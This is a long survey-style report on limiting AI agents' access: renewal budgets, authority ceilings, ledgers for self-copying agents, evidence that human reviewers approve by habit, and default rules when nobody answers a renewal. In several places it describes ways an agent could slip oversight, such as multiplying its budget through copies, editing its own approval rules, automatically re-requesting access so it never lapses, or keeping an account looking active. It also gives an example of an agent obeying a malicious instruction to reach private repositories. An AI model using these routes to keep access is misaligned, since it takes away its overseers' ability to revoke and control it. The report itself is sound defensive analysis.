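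Parkinson and colleagues limit renewal with a budget that refills over time, rather than a cap on the number of renewals. The agent uses up some of this budget for every minute it holds extra access, and more powerful access or repeated requests use up more of it. Sub-agents share their parent's budget, and when it runs out, the issuer withdraws all the extra access.

This limits powerful access much better than it limits modest access. In their example, the budget refills at 5 units a minute, and reading the code in one public repository uses 1.5 units a minute. If the agent renewed that access every hour, the extra deduction for repeated requests would add only about 8%, so it could keep reading forever. Reading and writing together use at least 12 units a minute, so the budget would run down and the agent would have to ask its owner for more.

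The formal guarantee has the same weakness. Over any period, the agent's total extra access, weighted by how powerful that access is, cannot exceed the starting budget plus any refills and anything the owner adds. Because the total refilled grows with time, the guarantee limits how much extra access an agent can hold at once or in a given month, but sets no date when that access must end.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a short simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. An agent following a malicious instruction gains access to eight private repositories and keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes before its budget runs out. It never publishes their contents, because a separate rule forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out, and the agent cannot use its budget to override that rule.

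### Ceilings that good results cannot raise

Companies often give an agent more freedom after it has done well. Zhang and Zhang accept this in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, but require a ceiling on that freedom that good performance cannot raise. The user sets the ceiling when granting access, and only a new grant from the user can replace it.

Call the ceiling *B*. It is the set of all effects that the agent may ever have under this grant, such as changing files in one project. At any moment, the agent's active authority *P* is some part of *B*. If the system proposes new authority *P*′, a monitor outside the agent's control allows only the part that falls within the ceiling:

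*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*

The agent can always give up authority. To regain it or get more, it has to meet the grant's conditions, which might include passing tests. An agent that fakes its test results could therefore get everything in *B*, but nothing outside it. To rely on a tighter limit than *B*, the operator needs evidence that the agent can't produce on its own, such as an independent evaluation or a new human signature.

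Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent cannot exceed the ceiling if four conditions hold. Every protected action must pass through the monitor, and the monitor must know everything an action could do. Any authority the agent passes on must stay within a ceiling the user set. Finally, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor. An agent that can edit its own approval rules would violate this last condition.

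The ceiling limits what an agent can do, but not how long it can keep doing it. Zhang and Zhang measure a grant's lifetime in protected actions, and they allow that number to be infinite. An agent could then keep using a grant for years without exceeding its ceiling.

They also let the user list the kinds of change that a grant may survive. Any other change, such as a new model, tool or stage of work, suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would fall within the ceiling. A coding agent that moves from testing software to deploying it would lose its grant if the user had approved only the testing. The rule would not suspend the grant of a forgotten mailbox agent that never changes.

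This work is entirely theoretical, and Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often harmless changes would interrupt an agent or how often users would have to approve it again. They also acknowledge that the ceiling is hard to choose, since a high one offers little protection and a low one gets in the way of useful work.

### Agents that replace or copy themselves

A limit on one agent can fail when that agent creates successors. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two modified versions of itself, each of which passes every check individually. If each inherits the original grant, together they can spend 200. The *ERC-8370* developer found a similar flaw in its contract, where three generations of agents could spend 300 under an original limit of 100.

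Zhu and Wang propose keeping a ledger, outside the agents' control, that treats all the versions as one family:

- **Replacement.** The old version loses its access in the same step that gives access to the new one, so the two can never act at once.
- **Copying.** The copies divide whatever the original had left, and the original stops.
- **Restoring an earlier version.** The restored agent gets a new identity, and what the family has already spent stays spent.
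- **Cancellation.** If someone cancels a version's authority, every later version that depends on it loses access too, including any that were offline at the time.

All versions in an agent's family share a fixed limit, counted in actions or other resources. The family needs a new grant from outside to get a fresh budget. A new version cannot approve itself, and several approvals from sources under the same control count as one. In one test, an agent used 90 units of a 100-unit budget before a new version replaced it, and the ledger allowed the new version only the remaining 10.

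Zhu and Wang tested the rules on 32 cases, of which 14 should be allowed and 18 refused. They compared their ledger with simpler rules that they wrote themselves:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Allow anything while the original session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse any version that differs from the original | 18 |
| Refuse credentials that descend from a cancelled one | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against its parent's ceiling | 29 |
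| Full ledger | 32 |

The separate ceiling check did well, but it missed one case in which copies shared a budget and two in which a version inherited authority it should have lost. Zhu and Wang also interrupted a replacement at 16 points, and each time the ledger recovered with exactly one active version.

They then applied the ledger to versions of two public self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both tests, only the new version could act. But for the Darwin Gödel Machine, they made one scripted edit to the code instead of letting the system modify itself freely.

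A perfect score on the authors' own cases is weak evidence of how the ledger would handle an agent trying to get around it. The prototype doesn't verify who is sending a command, which a real system would have to do. It also doesn't cover agents that merge their code and permissions, or anything an agent does without going through the ledger.

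## Human reviewers who approve by habit

Several designs that prevent an agent from renewing its own permissions leave the decision to a person. Ganesan's mandate needs a human signature, and Hartman's broker sends unusual requests to a human. This helps only if the person examines the request. In *habitual approval*, the person has stopped doing so, and their approval is little better than a timer as evidence that anyone still wants the agent.

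Researchers have measured how people handle approvals in companies' periodic checks of staff permissions and in the prompts coding agents show programmers. None of the studies below watched people renew an AI agent's access, so their numbers are a rough guide to such renewals.

### Access reviews that remove very little

In an access review, managers and system owners go through a list of who may use what, and confirm or remove each permission. Rules such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act push large organisations to hold these reviews, usually once a year. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%. They compared this with a real case in which reviewers removed only 1.2%.

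In one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They kept 67,116 permissions (93.9%), removed 887 (1.2%) and left 3,461 (4.8%) undecided. These figures come from a 2021 study reprinted in Groll's doctoral thesis (2025).

The 22.8% figure for excessive permissions is ten people's opinion about organisations in general. If it were true of this company, about 16,300 of its permissions would have been excessive, and the reviewers would have removed at most 5.4% of those. But a company that reviews every quarter may have already removed most of its excessive permissions. If only 1.2% of all its permissions were still excessive, the reviewers could have made every decision correctly.

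The researchers found mistakes in the reviewers' decisions. They trained a model on each reviewer's decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on whether a permission should stay. In the first version, the models voted to keep almost everything, partly because they had been trained on the decisions of people who did the same. The researchers then gave more weight to models trained on similar cases and ran the method on 36,181 decisions about one large application. It picked out 33 permissions that reviewers had probably been wrong to keep, and the company's experts confirmed 30 of them. The researchers had chosen strict settings to get a list short enough to check by hand, so 30 is a minimum and not a reliable estimate of the total.

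Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with habit. Two employees had left the company the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator kept four of their other permissions. The administrator may have read every line carefully but didn't know the employees had left. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

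Groll gives several reasons why an unsure reviewer leans towards keeping a permission. Somebody approved it once, presumably for a reason. A wrong removal stops a colleague from working, and everyone can see who caused it, while a wrong approval usually goes unnoticed unless someone abuses the access. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who wrongly keeps a permission shares the blame with everyone who approved it before. For an agent whose access is reviewed every quarter, that group grows with each renewal.

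Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions doesn't always help. One of the specialists recalled a company that required a note with each decision, and one reviewer there filled every box with question marks.

### An experiment with preset answers

Baumer and colleagues then tested whether a preset answer changes what reviewers do. They recruited 102 students at a German university, most of them in business informatics and IT security. Each student played the manager of a fictional marketing department with teams for graphic design, social media and events. A one-page document described what each team did, and a careful reader could work out every answer from it.

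All 102 students reviewed the same 160 permissions, of which 80 were needed and 80 were excessive. The software preselected "accept" on every line for 34 students, "reject" on every line for another 34, and nothing for the remaining 34. All of them could change any line.

The two middle columns below follow from the averages that Baumer and colleagues published.

| Preset answer | Permissions removed | Excessive ones removed (of 80) | Needed ones removed (of 80) | Average time |
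|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | about 60 | about 8 | 26 minutes |
| Accept | 66.1 | about 59 | about 7 | 19 minutes |
| Reject | 77.2 | about 64 | about 13 | 21 minutes |

With "reject" as the preset, students removed about ten more permissions than with no preset, and roughly half of the extra removals were mistakes. Accuracy, which Baumer and colleagues measured by giving equal weight to wrongly granted and wrongly missing access, did not improve. It was 89.4% with the reject preset and 91.9% with no preset, a difference that was not statistically significant.

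Their paper says the reject group removed *fewer* excessive permissions, because these made up a slightly larger share of what its average member kept (22.9% against 21.0%). A few careless people can raise such an average, and the group's totals suggest the opposite. By either measure, the effect on excessive permissions was small.

The accept preset saved seven minutes and hardly changed the number of removals. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people already tend to leave things as they are, so a preset that favours keeping adds little. They also recombined the data to show what would have happened if every preset had been right. The students would still have kept about 16 of the 80 excessive permissions.

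Without a preset, the students caught about 75% of the excess while spending around ten seconds on each line. The European company's reviewers probably did far worse, and the set-up explains much of the difference. Half the permissions the students saw were wrong, the facts fitted on one page, and no real colleague would lose access. The students also reviewed permissions only once, so they had no time to form a habit, although two of them still left the preset answer on all 160 lines.

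### Permission prompts from coding agents

People who work with coding agents face many more decisions, and make them in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they review plans more carefully. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and a command to list files leaves little room for such a preference.

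A better test is to plant a request that reviewers ought to refuse. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the prompt came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

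An automated classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had let through. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers stopped 6, or about 5%, less than half their usual rate. Having one of these testers review the commands the classifier let through would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

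Anthropic had a reason to want human review to look weak, because it published these results to explain why it was about to let the classifier, instead of the user, approve actions by default. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a bad command could not destroy a week of their work. A programmer with a production database to lose would perhaps read more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which normally makes people more careful. Anthropic does not say how the firm chose when each tester saw the command, so tiredness may not be the only cause of the fall from 17% to 5%.

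People did much better in a second experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took participants through a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the agent should have done. People who approved each action themselves let through 40.3% of the overreaching ones. With automated review, people let through 46.1% of the overreaching actions that reached them. People who had written standing rules in advance let through 66.8%, but they saw only the actions their own rules sent them, so the comparison does not show that writing rules makes people careless.

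For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." They then surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

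These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. The survey is more useful for showing what makes people check more closely. 76.6% of respondents said they do so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. A request to renew an agent's access would prompt neither kind of scrutiny, because it arrives on schedule, looks like the last one, and appears to change nothing.

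Even an attentive person can judge only what the prompt shows. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, usually by switching the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt had given too little information (some reports fall under both). One user was prompted to approve *python3 setup.py*, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. People post reports when something goes badly wrong, so the 290 can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail, but they include cases where it would be unfair to blame the user's attention.

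### Code reviewers over seven months

Habits take time to form, and most of these studies lasted less than a day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people over seven months in 2025. It used records from public software projects on GitHub, where AI agents propose code changes and human reviewers approve them, ask for revisions or just comment. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such proposals.

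| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's history in half, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

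Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half the proposals, so it would be wrong to call this rubber-stamping. The approval rate did rise, however, and Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have approved proposals to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many uneventful reviews.

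The study favours habit as the explanation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points left about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate stayed level commented as much as before. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because improvements in the agents' code would also have led reviewers to approve more and comment less. The agents did receive updates during 2025, and the study has no measure of code quality.

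Two other findings count against the simplest version of that reply. The proposals stayed about the same size, so reviewers were not just getting easier ones. People who reviewed several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. If only one agent had improved, its approvals should have risen more than the others'. But all three might have improved together. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, which fits growing and perhaps justified trust in the agents as well as it fits habit.

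The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this doesn't show whether reviewers were approving by habit, because it includes the time a proposal spends in the queue. A reviewer could leave a proposal overnight and then approve it in twenty seconds.

### When approving almost everything is right

The best defence of high approval rates is that most requests should be approved. Most commands from a coding agent are harmless, and most permissions on a manager's list belong to people who need them, so someone who approves 97% of requests may be right to do so.

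Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad. Let *q* be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and let *f* be the share of good ones that the reviewer refuses by mistake or for some other reason. Then

approval rate = 1 − *bq* − (1 − *b*)*f*

Suppose one request in 200 is bad and no reviewer refuses a good one. A reviewer who catches every bad request approves 99.5% of requests. One who catches 13.6% of the bad ones approves 99.93%, and one who never looks approves 100%. The best and worst reviewers differ by only half a percentage point, so a company can't tell from the approval rate which kind of reviewer it has.

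One in 200 is a guess, but it is probably the right order of magnitude. Anthropic ran an earlier version of its classifier on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It blocked 0.4% of them, which the company counted as false alarms. If dangerous actions had been common, the classifier would have blocked many more. Users refuse 3% of prompts, six times the share of bad requests in the example, so most refusals must be about something other than danger.

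The same arithmetic applies to the European company, where reviewers removed 1.2% of permissions. If 1.2% were excessive and no removals were wrong, reviewers caught every excessive permission. If 5% were excessive, they caught at most 24% of them, and if the specialists' figure of 22.8% is right, they caught about 5%. The 30 confirmed mistakes rule out the first case, but the catch rate could still be anywhere in a wide range below 100%.

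Approving requests without reading them can also be sensible. If reading a request takes ten seconds and one in 200 is bad, even a reviewer who never misses a bad request spends about 33 minutes reading for each one caught. That time is worth spending to stop a command that would wipe a customer database, but not one that would overwrite a scratch file.

So the defence is correct about most individual approvals, but it does not help a company that relies on its reviewers to stop the rare bad grant. A reviewer who approves everything will never stop one, even though almost all of those approvals will be right. Only a test with known bad requests, like the planted command, measures *q*.

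### Why people miss rare problems

People also get worse at noticing bad requests when few requests are bad. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. As targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the low-prevalence effect. Training doesn't remove the effect, which also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners.

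In laboratory studies, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

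*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes two possible reasons people miss rare targets. They may demand stronger evidence before saying a target is there, and they may give up the search sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of these misses to drifting attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

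All of these causes have counterparts in approving renewals. A manager who hasn't seen a bad renewal for a year may need a very good reason to refuse one, may click before reaching the line that matters, or may be distracted. But the tasks differ, because a screener can see a knife in a picture, while the evidence that a company no longer needs an agent may not be on the manager's screen at all.

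The approval studies fit the pattern.

| Study | How common bad requests were | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baumer and colleagues, no preset | 80 in 160 | about 75% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, approving each action | 7 in 18 | about 60% |
| Anthropic's testers | One in a session | 13.6% |

The tasks, people and stakes also differ, so the whole drop can't be attributed to rarity. No experiment here varied only the share of bad requests.

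The effect is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was a burst of frequent targets with feedback on the answers, and it also produced more false alarms.

### How long an unwanted grant survives

An operator can use a catch rate to estimate how long an unwanted agent keeps its access. Suppose a person decides on each renewal and refuses an unwanted one with probability *q*, independently each time. The chance that the grant survives *k* decisions is (1 − *q*)^*k*, and ending it takes 1/*q* decisions on average. The average is about 7 decisions when *q* is 13.6% and 20 when *q* is 5%.

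To get a length of time, let *p* be the period between renewals. An agent that becomes unwanted at a random moment waits *p*/2 on average for the next decision. Each miss then adds another *p*, and there are 1/*q* − 1 misses on average. The total is

average unwanted access = *p*(1/*q* − 1/2)

With a perfect reviewer this comes to *p*/2, the same average as under a fixed ceiling. The table compares that with the catch rates from the studies.

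| Catch rate | Taken from | Decisions needed, on average | Unwanted access with 90-day renewals | Still running after four decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 1 | 45 days | 0% |
| 75% | Students with no preset | 1.3 | 75 days | 0.4% |
| 13.6% | All testers | 7.4 | 617 days | 56% |
| 5% | Testers after 50 prompts | 20 | 1,755 days (4.8 years) | 81% |

A company might try to make up for weak reviewers by asking more often. With monthly renewals and the same 13.6% catch rate, the average time that unwanted access lasts falls from 617 days to 206. But the reviewers now face three times as many requests. If fatigue lowered their catch rate to 5%, the average would be 585 days, almost as long as before. Nobody has shown that monthly requests have this effect, and the 5% comes from people who had seen 50 prompts in a single session. Still, the calculation shows that a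 little fatigue could cancel nearly all the gain from a shorter period.

The assumption of independence makes reviews look more effective than they are. A reviewer who misjudged a grant in March will probably see the same name, description and earlier approvals in June, and may well make the same mistake. Suppose that half of a company's unwanted agents are easy to spot, with a catch rate of 26.2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 1%. The easy ones last about 4 decisions and the hard ones 100, so the average is about 52 decisions, compared with about 7 if every agent had the average catch rate of 13.6%. If reviewers can never recognise some of the agents, the average is infinite.

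Earlier approvals can also lower the catch rate directly, since reviewers take them as evidence that a grant is legitimate. Suppose the rate starts at 13.6% and halves after every approval. Reviewers then catch only about a quarter of the unwanted agents, and the rest keep their access for as long as someone keeps requesting renewal. The halving is invented, but it shows that a steadily falling catch rate can mean some agents are never caught, rather than caught late. A change of manager can raise the rate again. A new manager hasn't formed the habit of approving the agent and may ask what it is for if they don't recognise its name, although the earlier approvals remain on record.

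Automated reviewers have a similar weakness. At its 89% catch rate, the classifier would end a grant after 1.1 decisions on average if its mistakes were random. But a model often gives the same answer to the same request and evidence, so the 11% it misses may get through every time. Anthropic found that its earlier classifier usually recognised the danger in actions it wrongly allowed, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier counted as permission. It sometimes took the approval of a similar action as consent, which is very close to the mistake human reviewers make with an old grant.

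A stricter reviewer would shorten all of these times but would also remove more permissions that are still needed. In the students' review, people with no preset removed about 10% of the permissions that the department needed, and people with the reject preset removed about 16%. At those rates, a company that makes 800 renewal decisions a year about agents it wants to keep would wrongly reject about 80 with no preset and about 130 with the reject preset. Someone would notice and complain each time, and would probably remember who had clicked "reject".

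## What happens when nobody acts at expiry

Some renewal requests get no answer, perhaps because the manager is on holiday or the email went to someone who has left. Baumer and colleagues tested preset answers that a reviewer could see and change, but a system also needs a rule for when no reviewer responds. If a grant *lapses on silence*, it works like Gray and Cheriton's lease, and the holder loses access unless somebody renews it. If it *continues on silence*, the holder keeps access, and the end date is only a reminder to the reviewer.

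This rule can make a large difference to how long an unwanted agent keeps its access. The earlier formula for average unwanted access, *p*(1/*q* − 1/2), still holds if the grant continues on silence. If it lapses, the chance *s* that nobody answers also counts towards ending the grant, and the average becomes

*p*(1/(*q* + *s*) − 1/2)

In an invented example with 90-day renewals, a 10% chance of refusal and a 50% chance of silence, the average is 855 days if the grant continues on silence and 105 if it lapses. If the reviewer approves almost everything by habit and leaves only 2% of requests unanswered, lapsing on silence reduces the average only from 855 days to 705. Lapsing on silence therefore helps much less when reviewers approve without reading than when they ignore requests.

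Ending access when nobody responds also stops agents that the company wants. If a company receives 800 renewal requests a year for wanted agents and doesn't answer 5% of them, 40 of those agents lose their access.

### The choice in Microsoft Entra

An administrator who sets up an access review in Entra chooses in advance what happens if reviewers don't respond. Microsoft offers four options:

| Option | What happens to access nobody reviewed |
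|---|---|
| No change | It continues |
| Approve access | It continues, with an approval |
| Remove access | It ends |
| Take recommendations | The system follows its own recommendation |

A separate setting controls whether Entra removes access automatically. If it is off, an administrator has to apply the review's results by hand. A company can therefore choose "Remove access" and still have people keep their access because nobody applied the results. According to Microsoft, even with automatic removal, access denied on the first day of a ten-day review continues until the review ends.

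Reviewers can also answer "Don't know", in which case Microsoft lets the user keep the access and records the answer. If a review is set to remove access when the reviewer doesn't respond, answering "Don't know" apparently preserves a permission that would have ended with no response.

The "Take recommendations" option can amount to an idle limit. One of the standard recommendations is to approve anyone who has signed in during the past 30 days, whether or not a person performed the sign-in. If the mailbox agent has its own user account, its software could keep that account looking active. An example plan from Microsoft counts only interactive sign-ins within the past 90 days. That would remove the forgotten agent, but also a wanted agent whose account no person signs in to.

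Administrators have good reasons to prefer continuation. Microsoft warns that if they combine automatic removal with either "Remove access" or "Take recommendations", everyone could lose access to a resource because the reviewers failed to respond. The administrator who chose those settings would probably be blamed. Microsoft also advises companies to start with reviews whose results do not take effect automatically, and to record any access they remove so they can restore it quickly. This is sensible for a trial, but a company that never changes the trial settings will keep permissions nobody has reviewed. None of this shows how many administrators choose continuation.

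The default setting for undecided permissions can matter more than the reviewers' refusals. At the European company in Groll's thesis, reviewers left almost four times as many permissions undecided as they removed. Removing the undecided ones too would no doubt have taken away many that people needed.

Administrators can make lapsing less disruptive. For guests from outside the company, Entra can block sign-in for 30 days before deleting the account, which leaves time for someone to complain and an administrator to restore access. Microsoft also describes a three-stage review of a popular exception to a company's rules. Users first say whether they still need the exception, then their managers decide, and finally the group's owners review the shortened list. Anyone who doesn't respond loses the exception. The first stage works because users who no longer care about the exception have little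 reason to reply, so software that automatically answers "yes" would defeat it.

### Agents with a human sponsor

Microsoft offers a way to give AI agents permissions that expire if nobody acts. Each agent can have a *sponsor*, a person responsible for its access, and can receive permissions in a bundle with an end date. As that date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who may request an extension if company policy allows one. The request may require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the bundle expires and the agent loses the access it provided.

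When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager responsible for the agent. The manager may never have heard of the agent and may ignore the notice. The agent then stops if its access ends by default, but if access continues by default, it could run for years with a sponsor who knows nothing about it.

However, an agent can also request a bundle for itself through software. The request goes to approvers the company has chosen, so the agent can't necessarily grant itself access. But if the agent is programmed to send a new request whenever its access is about to end, the access will never lapse for lack of a request. Whether the agent keeps it depends on how carefully the approvers read the requests.

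The end date also covers only permissions in the bundle. Microsoft warns in *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* that permissions assigned directly to an agent do not expire. An agent with both kinds could lose access to one system on schedule but keep access to another indefinitely.

### Subscriptions after a card is replaced

Subscriptions provide better measurements of what defaults do. Most continue if the customer does nothing, because the company charges the customer's card every month until the customer cancels. When a bank replaces the card, the company usually can't collect the next payment until the customer enters the new details, so for a short time the subscription lapses if the customer does nothing.

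In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to study ten US subscription services. They followed 635,021 subscriptions in a large payment card network's records, all held by customers who got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. The share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 2 percentage points in an ordinary month and by 8 points a month in the two months around a card replacement. The difference varied widely between services. One lost 15 points a month around replacement and 1 point otherwise, while another lost 5 points around replacement and 3 otherwise.

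Grocery and petrol purchases on the account soon returned to normal, which suggests that most customers kept using it, though some might have moved their subscriptions to a different card. Not everyone who lapsed wanted to leave for good, since payments resumed within the 25-month study on about a fifth of the accounts where they had stopped for two months or more, for whatever reason.

Einav and colleagues then estimated how much longer people subscribe because of inertia. In one model, customers forget to consider cancelling and think about it in only 18% of ordinary months, on average across the services. In the other, they pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance. Inertia raises the services' revenue by an average of 87% in the first model and 120% in the second. Both models hold the original subscribers and prices fixed.

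The models also estimate what would happen if customers regularly had to choose whether to continue:

| Time between forced choices | Extra revenue if people forget | Extra revenue if cancelling is a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| No forced choice | 87% | 120% |
| 2 years | 80% | 110% |
| 1 year | 67% | 92% |
| 6 months | 49% | 63% |
| 3 months | 28% | 30% |
| 1 month | 0% | 0% |

A yearly choice to renew would leave about three quarters of the extra revenue in place. Revenue here closely tracks how long people stay subscribed, so if permissions became unwanted at a similar pace, a company's annual review would remove only about a quarter of the excess time, even if every reviewer paid full attention. More frequent choices do much better in the table, but the first model assumes that people are fully attentive at each one. People who had to renew every subscription monthly might start doing it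 by habit.

### Card updaters

Card networks offer updater services that can remove this forced choice. The bank reports the new card's details to the network, which passes them to companies that have the old card on file. The next payment then goes through without any action from the customer.

When Einav and colleagues checked their results by allowing for automatic updates by some merchants, their estimates of attention barely changed, but the estimated effect of inertia on revenue grew. The larger effect makes sense because, if some customers never faced a choice, the observed drop understates how many would have left if everyone had faced one.

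Card updaters are useful to people who want to keep paying for their insurance or phone service, but they also remove the accidental chance to reconsider that customers had when a card expired. Similarly, a company that automates the replacement of an agent's 90-day key keeps the agent running without interruption but loses a chance to reconsider its access.

### A newspaper that tried both defaults

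Card replacements show what happens to people who have already subscribed. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) also measures whether the default affects who signs up. In 2018, a large European newspaper offered trial subscriptions to about 1.4 million readers who had reached its paywall. It randomly assigned each reader a trial that would either become a paid subscription unless cancelled or end unless renewed. The price eventually rose to €34.99 a month, and subscribers had to cancel by phone, letter, email or a message through the website.

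The trials lasted two or four weeks and cost nothing or €0.99. For the two-week trial at €0.99, the newspaper made each offer to about 211,000 readers:

| | Continued on silence | Ended on silence |
|---|---|---|
| Took the trial | 182 | 475 |
| Still subscribed during the next two weeks | 85 (47%) | 75 (16%) |
| Share of those subscribers who visited the site in that time | 49% | 91% |

Automatic renewal produced ten more subscribers but fewer people who used their subscriptions, about 42 compared with 68. The numbers are small for such a large experiment, but they show that a default can maintain access that gets little use.

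Across the experiment, offering automatic renewal reduced the number of people who subscribed during the trial period by 35%. Miller and colleagues estimate that a subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85% chance of failing to do so in a given month. At that rate, cancelling takes almost seven months on average, and 14% of these subscribers are still paying after a year. Einav and colleagues found a similar average of 82%, but their figures for individual services range from about 50% to 96%.

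Miller and colleagues estimate that at least 83% of these inert readers anticipated their own inertia, which explains why so many avoided the automatic renewal. An administrator has less reason to be cautious about granting permissions. A forgotten newspaper subscription appears on a bank statement every month, while an agent's forgotten access to a mailbox may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. The 85% figure could therefore be too low for permissions.

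A lapsed permission also disrupts an agent more than a lapsed subscription disrupts a newspaper reader. The reader can subscribe again the next time an article looks interesting, but the agent may be halfway through paying suppliers. That risk justifies warning people well before the end date, but it is a weak argument for letting every unanswered request extend the permission.

### Emergency powers that need yearly renewal

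Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president who declares an emergency gains access to special legal powers, such as blocking foreign assets. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before that date, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Presidents have renewed it every year since, for the 46th time in November 2025. In Federal Register notices both titled *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, President Biden (2024) and President Trump (2025) gave the same reason in the same words: "Our relations with Iran have not yet normalized", and work on agreements signed in January 1981 is still under way. A second emergency over Iran, dating from 1995, is renewed separately, and Trump signed its renewal in March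 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

Identical wording doesn't prove that nobody thought about the decision. Both presidents may have wanted the sanctions to continue, and the stated facts had not changed. But the president who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them, so the yearly deadline doesn't bring anyone else into the decision. An agent that can approve its own extension is in much the same position.

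Congress receives the notice but does not have to approve it, so the emergency continues if Congress does nothing. To end an emergency against the president's wishes, Congress has to pass a resolution and override a veto with a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. In 2023 it ended the Covid-19 emergency with a resolution that Biden signed.

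Presidents also end emergencies by order instead of letting them lapse at the yearly deadline. A list from the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, includes three that presidents revoked this way, concerning Panama (1988–1990), Iraq (1990–2004) and Libya (1986–2004).

A permission is more likely to end on its expiry date when the holder needs other people's agreement to renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act gave US investigators broad access to business records in national security cases. It expired on 15 March 2020 because the House and Senate did not agree on an extension. Investigators could still use it in investigations that had begun before that date. A company makes a similar exception when it lets an agent finish a task after the agent's access expires, and it needs to decide how long that task may last.

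## Automatic checks before each renewal: signals, attestation and heartbeats

Software can also judge a renewal when no manager is available. Engineers have built or proposed three kinds of automatic check. Event signals notify a service that an account has changed. Attestation establishes which program is running and on which machine. Heartbeats show that a supervising program is still running. All three can end access much sooner than waiting for an hourly token to expire, but an agent that still works normally will pass them all, even if nobody wants it any more.

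### How an event ends a session early

The notices that Entra sends to cancel tokens early are part of a system called continuous access evaluation (CAE). Microsoft first tried shorter tokens, and found that they made applications less reliable "without eliminating risks". If the mailbox agent works through a user account, an early stop goes like this:

1. The agent's software asks Entra for a token and declares that it can handle an early rejection.
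2. Entra issues the token, and the software starts sending it to the mail service.
3. An administrator revokes the account's refresh tokens, and Entra sends the mail service a notice.
4. At the agent's next request, the mail service finds the notice and rejects the token, although it has not expired.
5. The software goes back to Entra, which reconsiders the account and its policies and asks for a new sign-in.

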